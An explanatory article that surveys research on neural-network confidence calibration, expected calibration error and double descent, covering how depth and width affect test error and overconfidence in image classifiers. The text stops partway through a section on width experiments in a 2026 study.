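# Double Descent and Confidence Calibration in Deeper and Wider Neural Networks

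## What are confidence, calibration and model size?

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by subject, gives a probability with each answer. People can rely on that probability only if it matches how often the network is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that as image classifiers grew, their probabilities rose further above the rate at which they were right, even though more layers and wider layers could reduce mistakes. Researchers have also found that very large networks often make fewer mistakes on new data than classical statistics would predict, a pattern they call double descent. This second finding seems to favor larger networks, while the calibration finding seems to favor smaller ones.

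The 2017 experiments by Guo and colleagues included a 32-layer Wide ResNet, a type of image classifier with unusually many units in each layer. They trained it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, and tested it on 10,000 further photographs. It picked the right class for 72% of them, but its average confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the class it picked, was about 87%. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) begins its analysis with this comparison. If the network's accuracy had matched its confidence, it would have made about 1,300 mistakes on the test photographs instead of 2,800.

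### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. A network for CIFAR-100 therefore produces 100 logits for every image. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a further step has to turn them into probabilities. That step is the softmax function. With K classes and a logit z<sub>k</sub> for class k, the probability of class k is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

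The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

Take three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts the first class with confidence 0.67. Now double all the logits, to 4, 2 and 0. The first class still wins, but its probability is now 0.87. The order of the logits fixes the answer, while the distances between them fix the confidence, and one can be right while the other is badly off. (Temperature scaling, the best-known repair for overconfidence, works by dividing all the logits by a single number.)

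Training sets the distances as well as the order. It adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit responds to its inputs, so as to lower the log loss on a set of labelled examples. For n examples, where p<sub>i</sub>(y<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that the network gives to the true class of example i, the log loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(y_i)$$

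An example whose true class gets probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the sum the most.

In principle, this loss should produce trustworthy probabilities. Suppose a large batch contains inputs that the network cannot distinguish. A share q of them belong to class A and the rest to class B, and the network gives class A the probability p. The average loss on the batch is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. The loss is therefore lowest when the network's probability equals the true frequency, and the same holds for any number of classes.

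The argument assumes that the network can give any probability to any input, and that the loss is measured on all the data the network might be given. Real training satisfies neither condition. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show how the first can fail even for logistic regression, a very simple classifier. In their example, one class has inputs spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other has inputs spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, where the classes overlap, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest log loss gives probabilities that do not match the frequencies. Logistic regression could match them perfectly by predicting 0.5 for every input, but its log loss would be higher. The second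 condition fails because training lowers the loss only on the training examples, and Błasiok and colleagues think this is why image classifiers from around 2017 were miscalibrated.

### Depth, width and error

Depth is the number of layers in a network, and width is the number of units or filters in each layer. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across an image to respond to one local pattern. Guo and colleagues varied depth and width separately. In one series they kept 64 filters in every layer and changed the number of layers, and in another they kept 14 layers and changed the number of filters. Doubling the depth roughly doubles the number of weights, but doubling the width roughly quadruples it, because each layer has twice as many filters and each filter takes input from twice as many filters in the layer before.

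Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the share of examples kept out of training that it gets wrong. Test error is usually higher, and the difference between the two is the generalisation gap. A network is overparametrised if it has more than enough capacity to fit every training example.

The interpolation threshold is the model size, or the length of training, at which training error first reaches about zero. Double descent is the pattern in which test error falls as capacity grows, rises near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again beyond it. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) compares the threshold to a phase transition, the critical point at which a material changes state. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that double descent does not guarantee that a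 bigger network is always better.

Both kinds of error depend only on which class has the largest logit. A wrong answer at confidence 0.35 counts the same as one at 0.99, so a plot of test error against model size does not show how confidence changes.

### Measuring calibration

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

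If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A classifier is overconfident at confidence 0.9 if only 80% of those predictions are correct, and underconfident if 95% are. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) notes in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the same model can be overconfident at one level and underconfident at another.

Calibration is a property of a set of predictions. A single prediction is either right or wrong, and neither outcome shows that a confidence of 0.8 was mistaken. Calibration also does not determine a single correct probability for each case. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) give the example of two weather forecasters who put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and 30%. Both can be perfectly calibrated, because the days on which the first forecasts 60% are a different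 set from the days on which the second forecasts 30%.

Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram, which groups test predictions into bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against confidence. A perfectly calibrated classifier gives points along the diagonal, and an overconfident one gives points below it. The diagram does not show how many predictions fall into each bin, so a wide gap between accuracy and confidence looks the same in a bin with five predictions as in a bin with five thousand.

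Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number and weights each bin by its share of the predictions. With n predictions in M bins, where B<sub>m</sub> is the set of predictions in bin m,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Here acc is the accuracy within the bin and conf is the average confidence within it. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions that fall into two bins:

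| Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0.95 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 |
| 40 | 0.65 | 26 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 |

The ECE is 0.09, or 9%, and all of it comes from the confident predictions. Subtracting overall accuracy (0.74) from average confidence (0.83) across all 100 predictions also gives 0.09, but this simpler calculation can miss large calibration errors. If 35 of the 40 less confident predictions had been correct instead of 26, overall accuracy would be 0.83, the same as average confidence, and the difference would be zero. The ECE would be 0.18, because the second bin would be underconfident by 0.225 and the formula uses absolute values, so the two bins' gaps don't cancel.

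For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 15.0% with 15 bins. This equals the gap between its average confidence (87%) and its accuracy (72%), as expected when a network is overconfident at nearly all confidence levels. In *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025; a different Guo) measured a similar 15.3% for a Wide ResNet on the same dataset before any correction. Newer designs are still overconfident, though less so, according to *V-ECE* (2026). ECE is an estimate, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that it can mislead because of chance variation in the sample or because opposite errors cancel within a bin.

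### Accuracy and calibration are separate properties

If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone make decisions. Gopalan and Hu use this kind of predictor, which always gives the average outcome, to show that calibration alone does not make predictions informative.

The same trick works for classifiers. If we keep the Wide ResNet's answers but replace every confidence with 0.72, its ECE on the test images drops from 15% to zero and its accuracy doesn't change. But its confidences no longer distinguish clear photographs from doubtful ones. They have lost what statisticians call refinement, which is how well a model's scores separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones, whether or not the scores are calibrated. Log loss depends on both calibration and refinement, so it can rank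 two models differently than ECE does.

High accuracy does not guarantee calibration. On CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes, the 32-layer Wide ResNet of Guo and colleagues was right 93% of the time and had an ECE of 4.5%. That ECE is large relative to the 7% of images the network got wrong. If it came entirely from overconfidence, the network's average confidence would imply fewer than half the mistakes it made.

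A model can be both accurate and well calibrated. If it gave the true probability of every class for every input, it would be perfectly calibrated and as accurate as the data allow, as Błasiok and colleagues also note. So if larger networks gain accuracy but lose calibration, the cause must be how people build and train them, or how they measure the result.

### Where the probability enters a decision

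Miscalibration does no harm if someone only wants the most likely class, but it matters when an action depends on the predicted probability. Gopalan and Hu give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where carrying one on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and going without one on a wet day has a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9 × p without it. The two are equal at p = 0.1, so the best rule is to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, no other rule based on the forecast alone does better, though a better forecaster could allow better decisions. If the forecast is miscalibrated, the rule can be wrong every time. For example, if it rains on 20% of the days with a 5% forecast, someone following the rule leaves the umbrella at home on all of those days, even though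 carrying it would have a lower average loss.

Many automated systems use this type of rule to divide work between a machine and a person. *GLiDE* (2026) describes the standard version, which accepts the model's answer if its confidence is at or above a threshold and otherwise passes the case on. If the threshold is 0.9, and all 60 predictions in the first row of the table above meet it while none in the second row do, the system accepts those 60. Their average confidence is 0.95, so whoever set the threshold would expect three mistakes among them, but there are twelve. Overconfidence is harmful here because the rule exempts accepted predictions from review, so no person checks any of the twelve mistakes.

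In 2017, Guo and colleagues gave two examples of such handovers. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network is unsure, and a diagnostic system should call in a doctor when it is unsure. Medicine now uses such systems. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a study of more than 460,000 women in the German breast-screening programme. The study used software that marks a mammogram as normal or suspicious only when it is confident and otherwise makes no prediction.

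In *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy* (2026), Prat, Mahmud and colleagues asked GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, for the probability that an image of the bladder wall showed a malignant tumour. GPT-5 wrote the probability as part of its answer, so the figure did not come directly from a softmax over diagnoses. When it classified all 1,433 images taken under white light, it was right on 86.7%. When the researchers set aside the doubtful images for human review, it was right on 98.1% of the remaining 62%. That second figure is probably slightly too high, because the 1,433 images include the 287 that the team used to choose its thresholds.

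To choose the thresholds, Prat and colleagues assigned a penalty of 2 to a missed tumour, 1 to a false alarm and 0.15 to a referral to a human. If the model's probability p of malignancy were perfectly calibrated, these penalties would determine the thresholds without further data. The average penalty would be 2p for calling an image benign and 1 − p for calling it malignant, so referral would have the lowest average penalty whenever p lay between 0.075 and 0.85. The team instead searched for the best thresholds on labelled images, which gave 0.05 and 0.85 for GPT-5. Such a search can compensate for some miscalibration because it tests each threshold against real outcomes. A hospital without its own labelled images would have to derive the thresholds from the penalties, and would then depend entirely on the model's calibration.

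## Why can test error fall, rise and fall again as a network grows?

In double descent, test error falls and then rises as a network grows, but falls again once the network is larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. Statisticians traditionally explain the first fall and rise by splitting test error into bias and variance. Bias is how far a model's average prediction would be from the truth if it were trained on many different samples of data, and variance is how much its predictions would differ from one sample to the next. A model that is too small has high bias because it cannot represent the real pattern. As it grows, its bias falls, but its variance rises because it also starts to fit chance features of its training sample. On this account, test error should follow a U-shaped curve, and a network large enough to fit every training example should do badly on new ones.

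### Early observations

The pattern is older than deep learning. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues varied the number of training examples for linear classifiers on artificial data. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved that, for some very large models of this type, performance is worst when there are exactly as many examples as features and improves as soon as the two numbers differ. Ten years later Duin found similar curves on real data by varying the number of features.

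Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, named the pattern and found it in several kinds of model, including random forests, which are collections of decision trees. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer network on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The first layer's weights were random and fixed, so training only determined how to combine its N outputs, or features. As N grew towards 10,000, test error fell and then rose in the usual U shape. At N = 10,000, with as many features as training examples, the network fitted the training data exactly for the first time and was useless for classifying new digits. As N grew further, test error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U.

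Belkin and colleagues saw a similar curve when they trained all the weights of a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 images of digits. The network had to fit ten outputs for each image, or 40,000 numbers in all, and the interpolation threshold was at about 40,000 parameters. That is only about 50 hidden units for images of this size.

### Double descent in deep networks

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the same curve in much larger networks. Their main experiments used ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier in which shortcuts add the input of each block of layers to its output. Its layers fall into four groups, with k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters per layer. The standard version has k = 64. The team varied the width by training versions with k up to 64, but kept the depth fixed at 18 layers.

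They trained each network for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Training for this long let each network fit as much of the data as it could. They added random crops and mirror images of the training photographs, but didn't use weight decay or dropout, two common ways to limit overfitting. In some runs they also added label noise by replacing 5% to 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones, which they kept the same throughout the run.

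On CIFAR-10 with ordinary labels, test error levelled off around the interpolation threshold and then kept falling. With label noise, the plateau became a peak. On CIFAR-100, a peak appeared even without added noise. Label noise, image augmentation and extra training examples all make a dataset harder to fit, so they move the interpolation threshold towards wider networks, and each time the peak moved in the same direction. This is good evidence that the peak comes from networks being barely able to fit the training data, since a peak caused by a particular network size would not have moved.

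Nakkiran and colleagues also found peaks in test error when they trained 5-layer convolutional networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. When they trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to translate text, test loss peaked even without added label noise. They view label noise as a stand-in for harder data, meaning data whose real structure the networks cannot represent well.

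### Training time and the amount of data

A network's parameter count does not determine where its threshold lies, because the same network can fit more examples if it trains for longer. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined the effective model complexity (EMC) of a whole training procedure T, which includes the network, the optimiser and the length of training. For data from a distribution D and a small tolerance ε,

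$$\text{EMC}_{D,\varepsilon}(T) = \max\{\,n : \mathbb{E}_{S \sim D^n}[\text{Error}_S(T(S))] \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

Here S is a random training set of n examples, and Error<sub>S</sub> is the error on S. EMC is the largest number of examples that the procedure can fit almost perfectly on average. The team used ε = 0.1.

The team hypothesizes that any change that raises EMC should lower test error if EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples, n. If EMC is close to n, such a change may raise or lower test error. They could not specify how wide this critical zone is, and they admit that the hypothesis is informal. This makes it hard to refute, because one can always claim that a failed prediction fell inside the zone.

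The hypothesis extends double descent to training time. Longer training raises EMC, so a large network can cross the threshold during a single run. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this in wide ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. Test error fell, rose as training error approached zero, and fell again. In a medium-sized network that could barely fit the data by the end of training, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early gave the best result. In a small network, it fell throughout. Without added label noise, they found no peak over training time on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, even though CIFAR-100 had shown one as width increased.

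The test error curve over training time may also have a separate cause. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) describes earlier work on linear regression in which the features had different scales. Gradient descent learned them at different times, and each contributed its own U-shaped error curve. U-shaped curves with low points at different times can add up to a curve that falls, rises and falls again.

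EMC may also explain how extra data can do harm. If a network comfortably fits its training set, adding examples brings n closer to EMC and can push the network into the critical zone. Nakkiran and colleagues compared translation transformers trained on 4,000 and 18,000 samples. The larger training set gave a lower loss at most model sizes, but some transformers did worse with it. For 5-layer networks on CIFAR-10, four times as many images brought no improvement over a range of widths.

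### The mechanism in least squares

Least-squares regression shows the same peak and is simple enough to work through by hand. The model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features, and training finds the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors on the training examples.

Suppose there are two training examples, and the correct answer is 1 for both. The first is labeled 1.0, but the second is labeled 1.1 because of a measurement error. Each example has three features, but only the first, which equals 1 in both examples, is relevant. The table shows what happens as we add the other two features to the model, and what each model predicts for a new input whose features all equal 1 and whose correct answer is also 1.

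| Features | First example | Second example | Fitted weights | New prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1) | (1) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.1) | 1, 1 | 2.00 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.1, 1) | 1, 0.01, 0.10 | 1.11 |

With one weight and two examples, the model cannot fit both labels, so it settles on their average and halves the measurement error.

With two weights, exactly one solution fits both labels. The examples differ only in the second feature, by 0.1, so that feature must have a weight of 1 to produce the 0.1 difference in the labels. This weight is ten times as large as the measurement error that caused it.

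With three weights, infinitely many solutions fit both labels, including the bad solution (1, 1, 0), but training does not arrive at that one. Nakkiran (2019) explains in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* that gradient descent starting from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In the example, this solution fits most of the 0.1 difference with the third feature, which needs only a small weight, so adding an irrelevant feature improves the prediction. Loog and colleagues cite an experiment by Skurichina and Duin in which adding random features also improved a classifier at the threshold.

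The difference of 0.1 was chosen to be small for the example, but random data also produce such small differences near the threshold. Nakkiran considers d features and d − 1 examples, which cover all but one of the d possible directions. A new random example lies mostly in the covered directions, with only a small part in the remaining one. The model must use that small part to fit the new label exactly, noise included, which requires large weights. When there are far fewer examples than features, each new example has a large part in uncovered directions, and the problem disappears.

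For inputs with independent, normally distributed features, Nakkiran gives formulas for the expected test error. If β is the vector of true weights and σ is the standard deviation of the label noise, the squared error above the unavoidable σ² is approximately

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right)\|\beta\|^2 + \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n} \quad (n<d), \qquad\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d} \quad (n>d)$$

The first term is the part of the true weights that n examples are too few to reveal. The terms with σ² come from label noise, and they grow without limit as n approaches d. Nakkiran's own example has d = 1,000, σ = 0.1 and ‖β‖ = 1, which gives these values:

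| Examples (n) | Error from unrevealed weights | Error from noise | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,010 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Predicting zero for every input would give an error of 1.00. Regression does no better than that with 990 examples, although it does five times better with 900.

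The table varies the number of examples, whereas a growing network gains parameters while its training set stays fixed. Test error still peaks where the numbers of parameters and examples are equal, but the fall beyond the peak depends on what the extra features contribute. Belkin and colleagues argue that extra features let training find a smoother function. In one illustration, they exactly fitted 10 data points with a single input variable, first using 40 random features and then 4,000. The norm of the weights, adjusted for the number of features, fell from about 695 to about 159, and the fitted curve looked smoother. In their MNIST experiment, the norm was largest at the threshold and fell as they added features.

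A small norm helps only if the true function also has a small norm. In Nakkiran's first formula, the error rises towards ‖β‖² as d grows without limit with n and ‖β‖ fixed, so after the second descent the model would slowly become useless again. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly attributes the second descent to overparametrisation combined with a benign rule for selecting a solution. It also notes that double descent is consistent with splitting error into bias and variance. The classical account's only mistake was to assume that variance keeps rising with size, when it can peak at the threshold and then fall.

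### From least squares to deep networks

Mathematicians can derive the peak in test error exactly for linear regression and for networks with fixed random features, but Huang and Deng note that the situation is more complex in deep networks. *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (Singh, Lucchi and colleagues, 2022) argues that the linear analyses ignore the choice of loss function and do not adequately describe networks of ordinary width.

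Nakkiran and colleagues think that something similar happens in both cases. At the threshold, effectively only one network of that size fits the training data, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels ruins its predictions elsewhere. In a larger network, SGD can find a solution that fits the wrong labels and still does well on new data. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports that large networks fitted both clean and noisy labels smoothly, and confidently predicted even the wrong labels over large volumes around the training points, rather than only in a tiny region around each mislabelled example.

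In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) explains the second descent by flatness. A solution is flat if changing its weights slightly hardly changes the loss. One measure of this is the effective dimensionality

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}$$

where each λ<sub>i</sub> describes how sharply the loss curves in one direction, and α is a positive constant. Sharply curved directions add nearly 1 to the sum and flat ones add nearly 0, so the sum roughly counts the parameters that the data determine. As Wilson widened a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, this number rose until the network could fit the data and then fell along with the test loss. Wilson's explanation is that flat solutions take up a growing share of all the possible weight settings as a network grows, which makes them easier for training to find.

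If so, flat solutions should be easy to find without SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, had already tested this by repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only the networks that classified every training image correctly. This is very slow, so they used only two classes and at most a few dozen training images. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, the random networks averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images, compared with 96.3% for networks trained with SGD. Widening the networks improved the SGD results and left the random ones almost unchanged. Wilson cites an earlier experiment in which random networks did about as well as trained ones, but Peleg and Hein traced that result to poorly chosen starting weights, which had made SGD stop too soon. On these small tasks, the benefit of width came from SGD rather than from the share of good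 solutions among all those that fit the training images.

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, treat log loss as the length of a code that describes the labels with the model's probabilities. They compare a trained network with a Bayes predictor, which averages the probabilities from many weight settings and gives more influence to settings that fit the data and were plausible beforehand. They prove that a trained model's test log loss exceeds the lowest possible value by at most the sum of four terms:

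- the effect of any mismatch between the real data and the model family
- the loss that even the best predictor must accept, in the worst case, because it does not know the right weights in advance
- the extra cost of an imperfect choice of which weights are plausible
- the largest gap between the trained model and the Bayes predictor

The loss from not knowing the weights can only increase as the model family grows, so it cannot cause the second descent. Cheng and Spiegel suspect that the cause is the gap between the trained model and the Bayes predictor. To test this, they gave CIFAR-10 images entirely random labels, which removes the mismatch term because a network can represent the true label distribution by giving each of the ten classes a probability of 1/10. These probabilities give a log loss of log 10, or 2.303. Close to the threshold, networks trained with SGD had an average log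 loss of 8.659, while an approximate Bayes predictor, made by averaging networks, had a log loss of 2.303.

Every classifier gets about 90% of random labels wrong, so this peak reflects excess confidence and is weak evidence about error. With 20% label noise, the individual networks' error also peaked. Cheng and Spiegel did not estimate all four terms, and they caution that the gap may not dominate in every setting.

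### Depth does not behave like width

Almost all of this evidence comes from making networks wider. Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler (2021), in *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks*, kept the width fixed and added layers instead. They trained ResNets with up to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images, at widths of 16, 32 and 64 filters in the first group of layers. Every network reached 100% training accuracy, so all were past the interpolation threshold. Widening such networks lowered their test error. At all three widths, deepening them lowered test loss only up to a point, after which it rose. The perfect training accuracy shows that this rise was not due to a failure of training.

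Nichani and colleagues explain the rise with a simplified model, a linear convolutional network with infinitely many filters. Training it is equivalent to a regression that measures the similarity of two images x and x′ as

$$K_D(x, x') = x^\top \Theta_D\, x'$$

where the matrix Θ<sub>D</sub> depends only on the design of the network and its depth D. Consider a design that averages over the whole image at the end and treats everything outside the image as zero. At depth zero, the formula compares only the total brightness of two images. Each further layer replaces every entry of the matrix with a sum of neighbouring entries, up to a constant factor. At infinite depth, only the diagonal of the matrix remains. The formula then compares images pixel by pixel and ignores how neighbouring pixels vary together, which is a poor way to recognise objects. Intermediate depths combine nearby pixels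 and can suit the task better. When Nichani and colleagues applied the linear model to MNIST digits, test loss was lowest at about the depth where Θ<sub>D</sub> best matched the direction useful for prediction.

Many solutions can fit the training data, and depth changes which one training selects. That change can be for the worse, even when the network does more than barely fit the data. Peleg and Hein reached a similar conclusion on small datasets. Adding layers made the random networks less accurate, and the trained ones either got worse or stayed the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, and they note that deeper networks often do well with enough data.

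In other experiments too, the effect of depth depended on the task and the network's width. *Is deeper better?* (2020) found that it depended strongly on the task, even in simple classification problems. In *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026), Cheng, Liu and colleagues (a different Cheng) varied depth and width together. On CIFAR-10, test loss fell and then rose again as they added layers. On CIFAR-100 they saw no such rise, though their networks may not have been deep enough to show one. Extra depth hurt narrow networks more than wide ones.

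Image classifiers such as EfficientNet have improved with depth, which seems to contradict the findings of Nichani and colleagues. They reply that those networks did not fit their training data completely. They add that the original ResNet paper included a network of about 1,000 layers that did worse on new images than shallower ones.

### Regularisation and practical relevance

Regularisation is any technique that discourages overly complex solutions, and it can remove the peak. Ridge regression, for example, adds λ‖w‖² to the squared error, where w is the vector of weights and λ sets the penalty's strength. In the example with two features and two labels, λ = 0.1 changes the weights from (1, 1) to about (1.00, 0.10) and lowers the prediction from 2.00 to 1.09. The second weight can shrink because the model no longer fits the incorrect label of 1.1 exactly.

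*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) proves a more general result for certain kinds of linear regression. With the best possible λ at each size, adding examples or features never raises the expected test error. An arbitrary penalty may be too weak to prevent a peak. Nakkiran and colleagues still saw double descent in convolutional networks trained with weight decay, a penalty similar to that of ridge regression, on data with 20% label noise. Some methods avoid the peak without an added penalty. Loog and colleagues point to linear support vector machines, classifiers that keep the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the training examples. Their error showed no peak in the early experiments.

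Stopping training when test error is lowest often removes the peak as well, because the network never reaches zero training error. Nakkiran and colleagues report one exception, ResNets on CIFAR-100 without label noise, where test error still peaked as width increased, even with optimal early stopping.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, conclude that double descent is of little practical concern, because developers normally use early stopping and other regularisation, and major studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size do not generally show the pattern. They also doubt that the number of parameters is a good measure of complexity. They think the phenomenon is useful for testing general theories of deep learning, but see little value in explanations that apply only to double descent.

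Large language models show no peak, which the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues would predict if those models stay well below the threshold. Wilson notes that many language models are not overparametrised. Belkin and colleagues made a similar point about ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. By their rule, the number of parameters needed to fit a dataset is the number of examples multiplied by the number of classes. That is about a billion for ImageNet, more than many ImageNet networks had at the time. But ordinary networks are often large enough to pass the threshold on small datasets such as CIFAR, so the second descent matters there even if nobody trains a network at the peak.

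Wilson also sees nothing mysterious in double descent, but for a different reason. Statistical theory that is decades old already allows large models to do well on new data. One such result holds for any model h that training might select from a countable set. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(h) - \hat{R}(h) \;\le\; \Delta\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\,P(h)}}$$

Here R(h) is the expected error on new data, R̂(h) is the training error, Δ is the range of possible errors on one example, and P(h) is a weight that someone assigned to h before seeing the data. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. If models that can be stored in a short computer file receive large weights, a huge network has a good guarantee as long as it fits the data and compresses well. Wilson cites a guarantee of this type that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters on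 CIFAR-10 to 16.6%, with 95% probability.

According to Wilson, larger networks in the second descent fit the training data about equally well but compress better, so their guarantees improve. The theory explains a network's good performance once the network is known to be compressible. Wilson calls it "a fascinating open question" why training tends to produce more compressible solutions in larger networks.

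## Do deeper and wider image classifiers become worse calibrated?

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks made fewer mistakes but had higher calibration errors. Later researchers saw the same tendency within many types of network, but it was often weak and had exceptions. A network's type and training method could affect calibration more than its size.

### The 2017 experiments

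Guo and colleagues varied depth and width separately in ResNets trained on CIFAR-100. In both cases, test error fell and ECE rose as the networks grew. The smallest networks were already somewhat miscalibrated.

Each series changed only depth or only width, so they are good evidence about both, but only for one type of network on one dataset. The series do not explain the effect, and Guo and colleagues wrote that they "cannot claim causality". They suspected that larger networks are worse calibrated because they fit their training sets more completely. A network that already classifies nearly every training image correctly can still lower its training log loss by becoming more confident. Guo and colleagues did not trace a double-descent curve, report a peak in test error or locate the interpolation threshold, so their results do not show how ECE behaves around that threshold.

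Their paper opens with a more dramatic comparison, between LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, and a ResNet with 110 layers. On CIFAR-100, LeNet had an ECE of 4.85% and the ResNet had one of 16.53%, although the ResNet was more accurate. This comparison does not isolate depth, because the two designs differ in many other ways. The results for other networks show how much those differences can matter:

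| Network | Layers | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | 5 | 3.02% | 4.85% |
| Wide ResNet | 32 | 4.52% | 15.0% |
| DenseNet | 40 | 3.28% | 10.37% |
| ResNet with stochastic depth | 110 | 4.12% | 12.67% |
| ResNet | 110 | 4.6% | 16.53% |

DenseNet, which passes the output of each layer directly to many later ones, was deeper than the Wide ResNet but better calibrated. Stochastic depth, a training method that skips randomly chosen layers at each step, lowered the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 by almost four percentage points without changing the number of layers. Calibration also depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the ECEs of all five networks were within 1.6 percentage points of each other. On photographs of house numbers, an easy task with about 600,000 training images, a 152-layer ResNet with stochastic depth had an ECE of 0.44%.

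Guo and colleagues also tested two features of training that had changed as networks grew. One was batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training so that their average and spread stay similar from batch to batch. It helped make very deep networks practical. When the team added it to a 6-layer convolutional network, accuracy improved slightly but ECE got worse, at both low and high learning rates. Batch normalisation could therefore explain some of the calibration gap between older, shallower designs and newer, deeper ones.

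The other was weight decay, the penalty on large weights. The best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much of it as earlier ones. In the 110-layer ResNet, ECE kept falling as weight decay increased well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. It rose slightly at the very end, which the team thought might be because the penalty was strong enough to disrupt training. Choosing the amount of weight decay by accuracy alone therefore gives a less well calibrated network than the same design could provide.

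### Changing only the width

Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) ran the cleanest recent test of width in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*. They trained two types of convolutional network on CIFAR-100 at 18 widths in total, each from five random starting points. They kept depth and training method the same within each type. The first type, ScaleCNN, is a plain network with four blocks of layers, and the number of filters doubles from one block to the next. The table shows how its results changed with the number of filters in the first block.

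| Filters in first block | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 22,000 | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 80,000 | 56.7% | 3.7% |
| 12 | 175,000 | 62.9% | 5.9% |
| 16 | 307,000 | 66.5% | 7.3% |
| 24 | 680,000 | 70.1% | 9.8% |
| 32 | 1.2 million | 71.8% | 11.0% |
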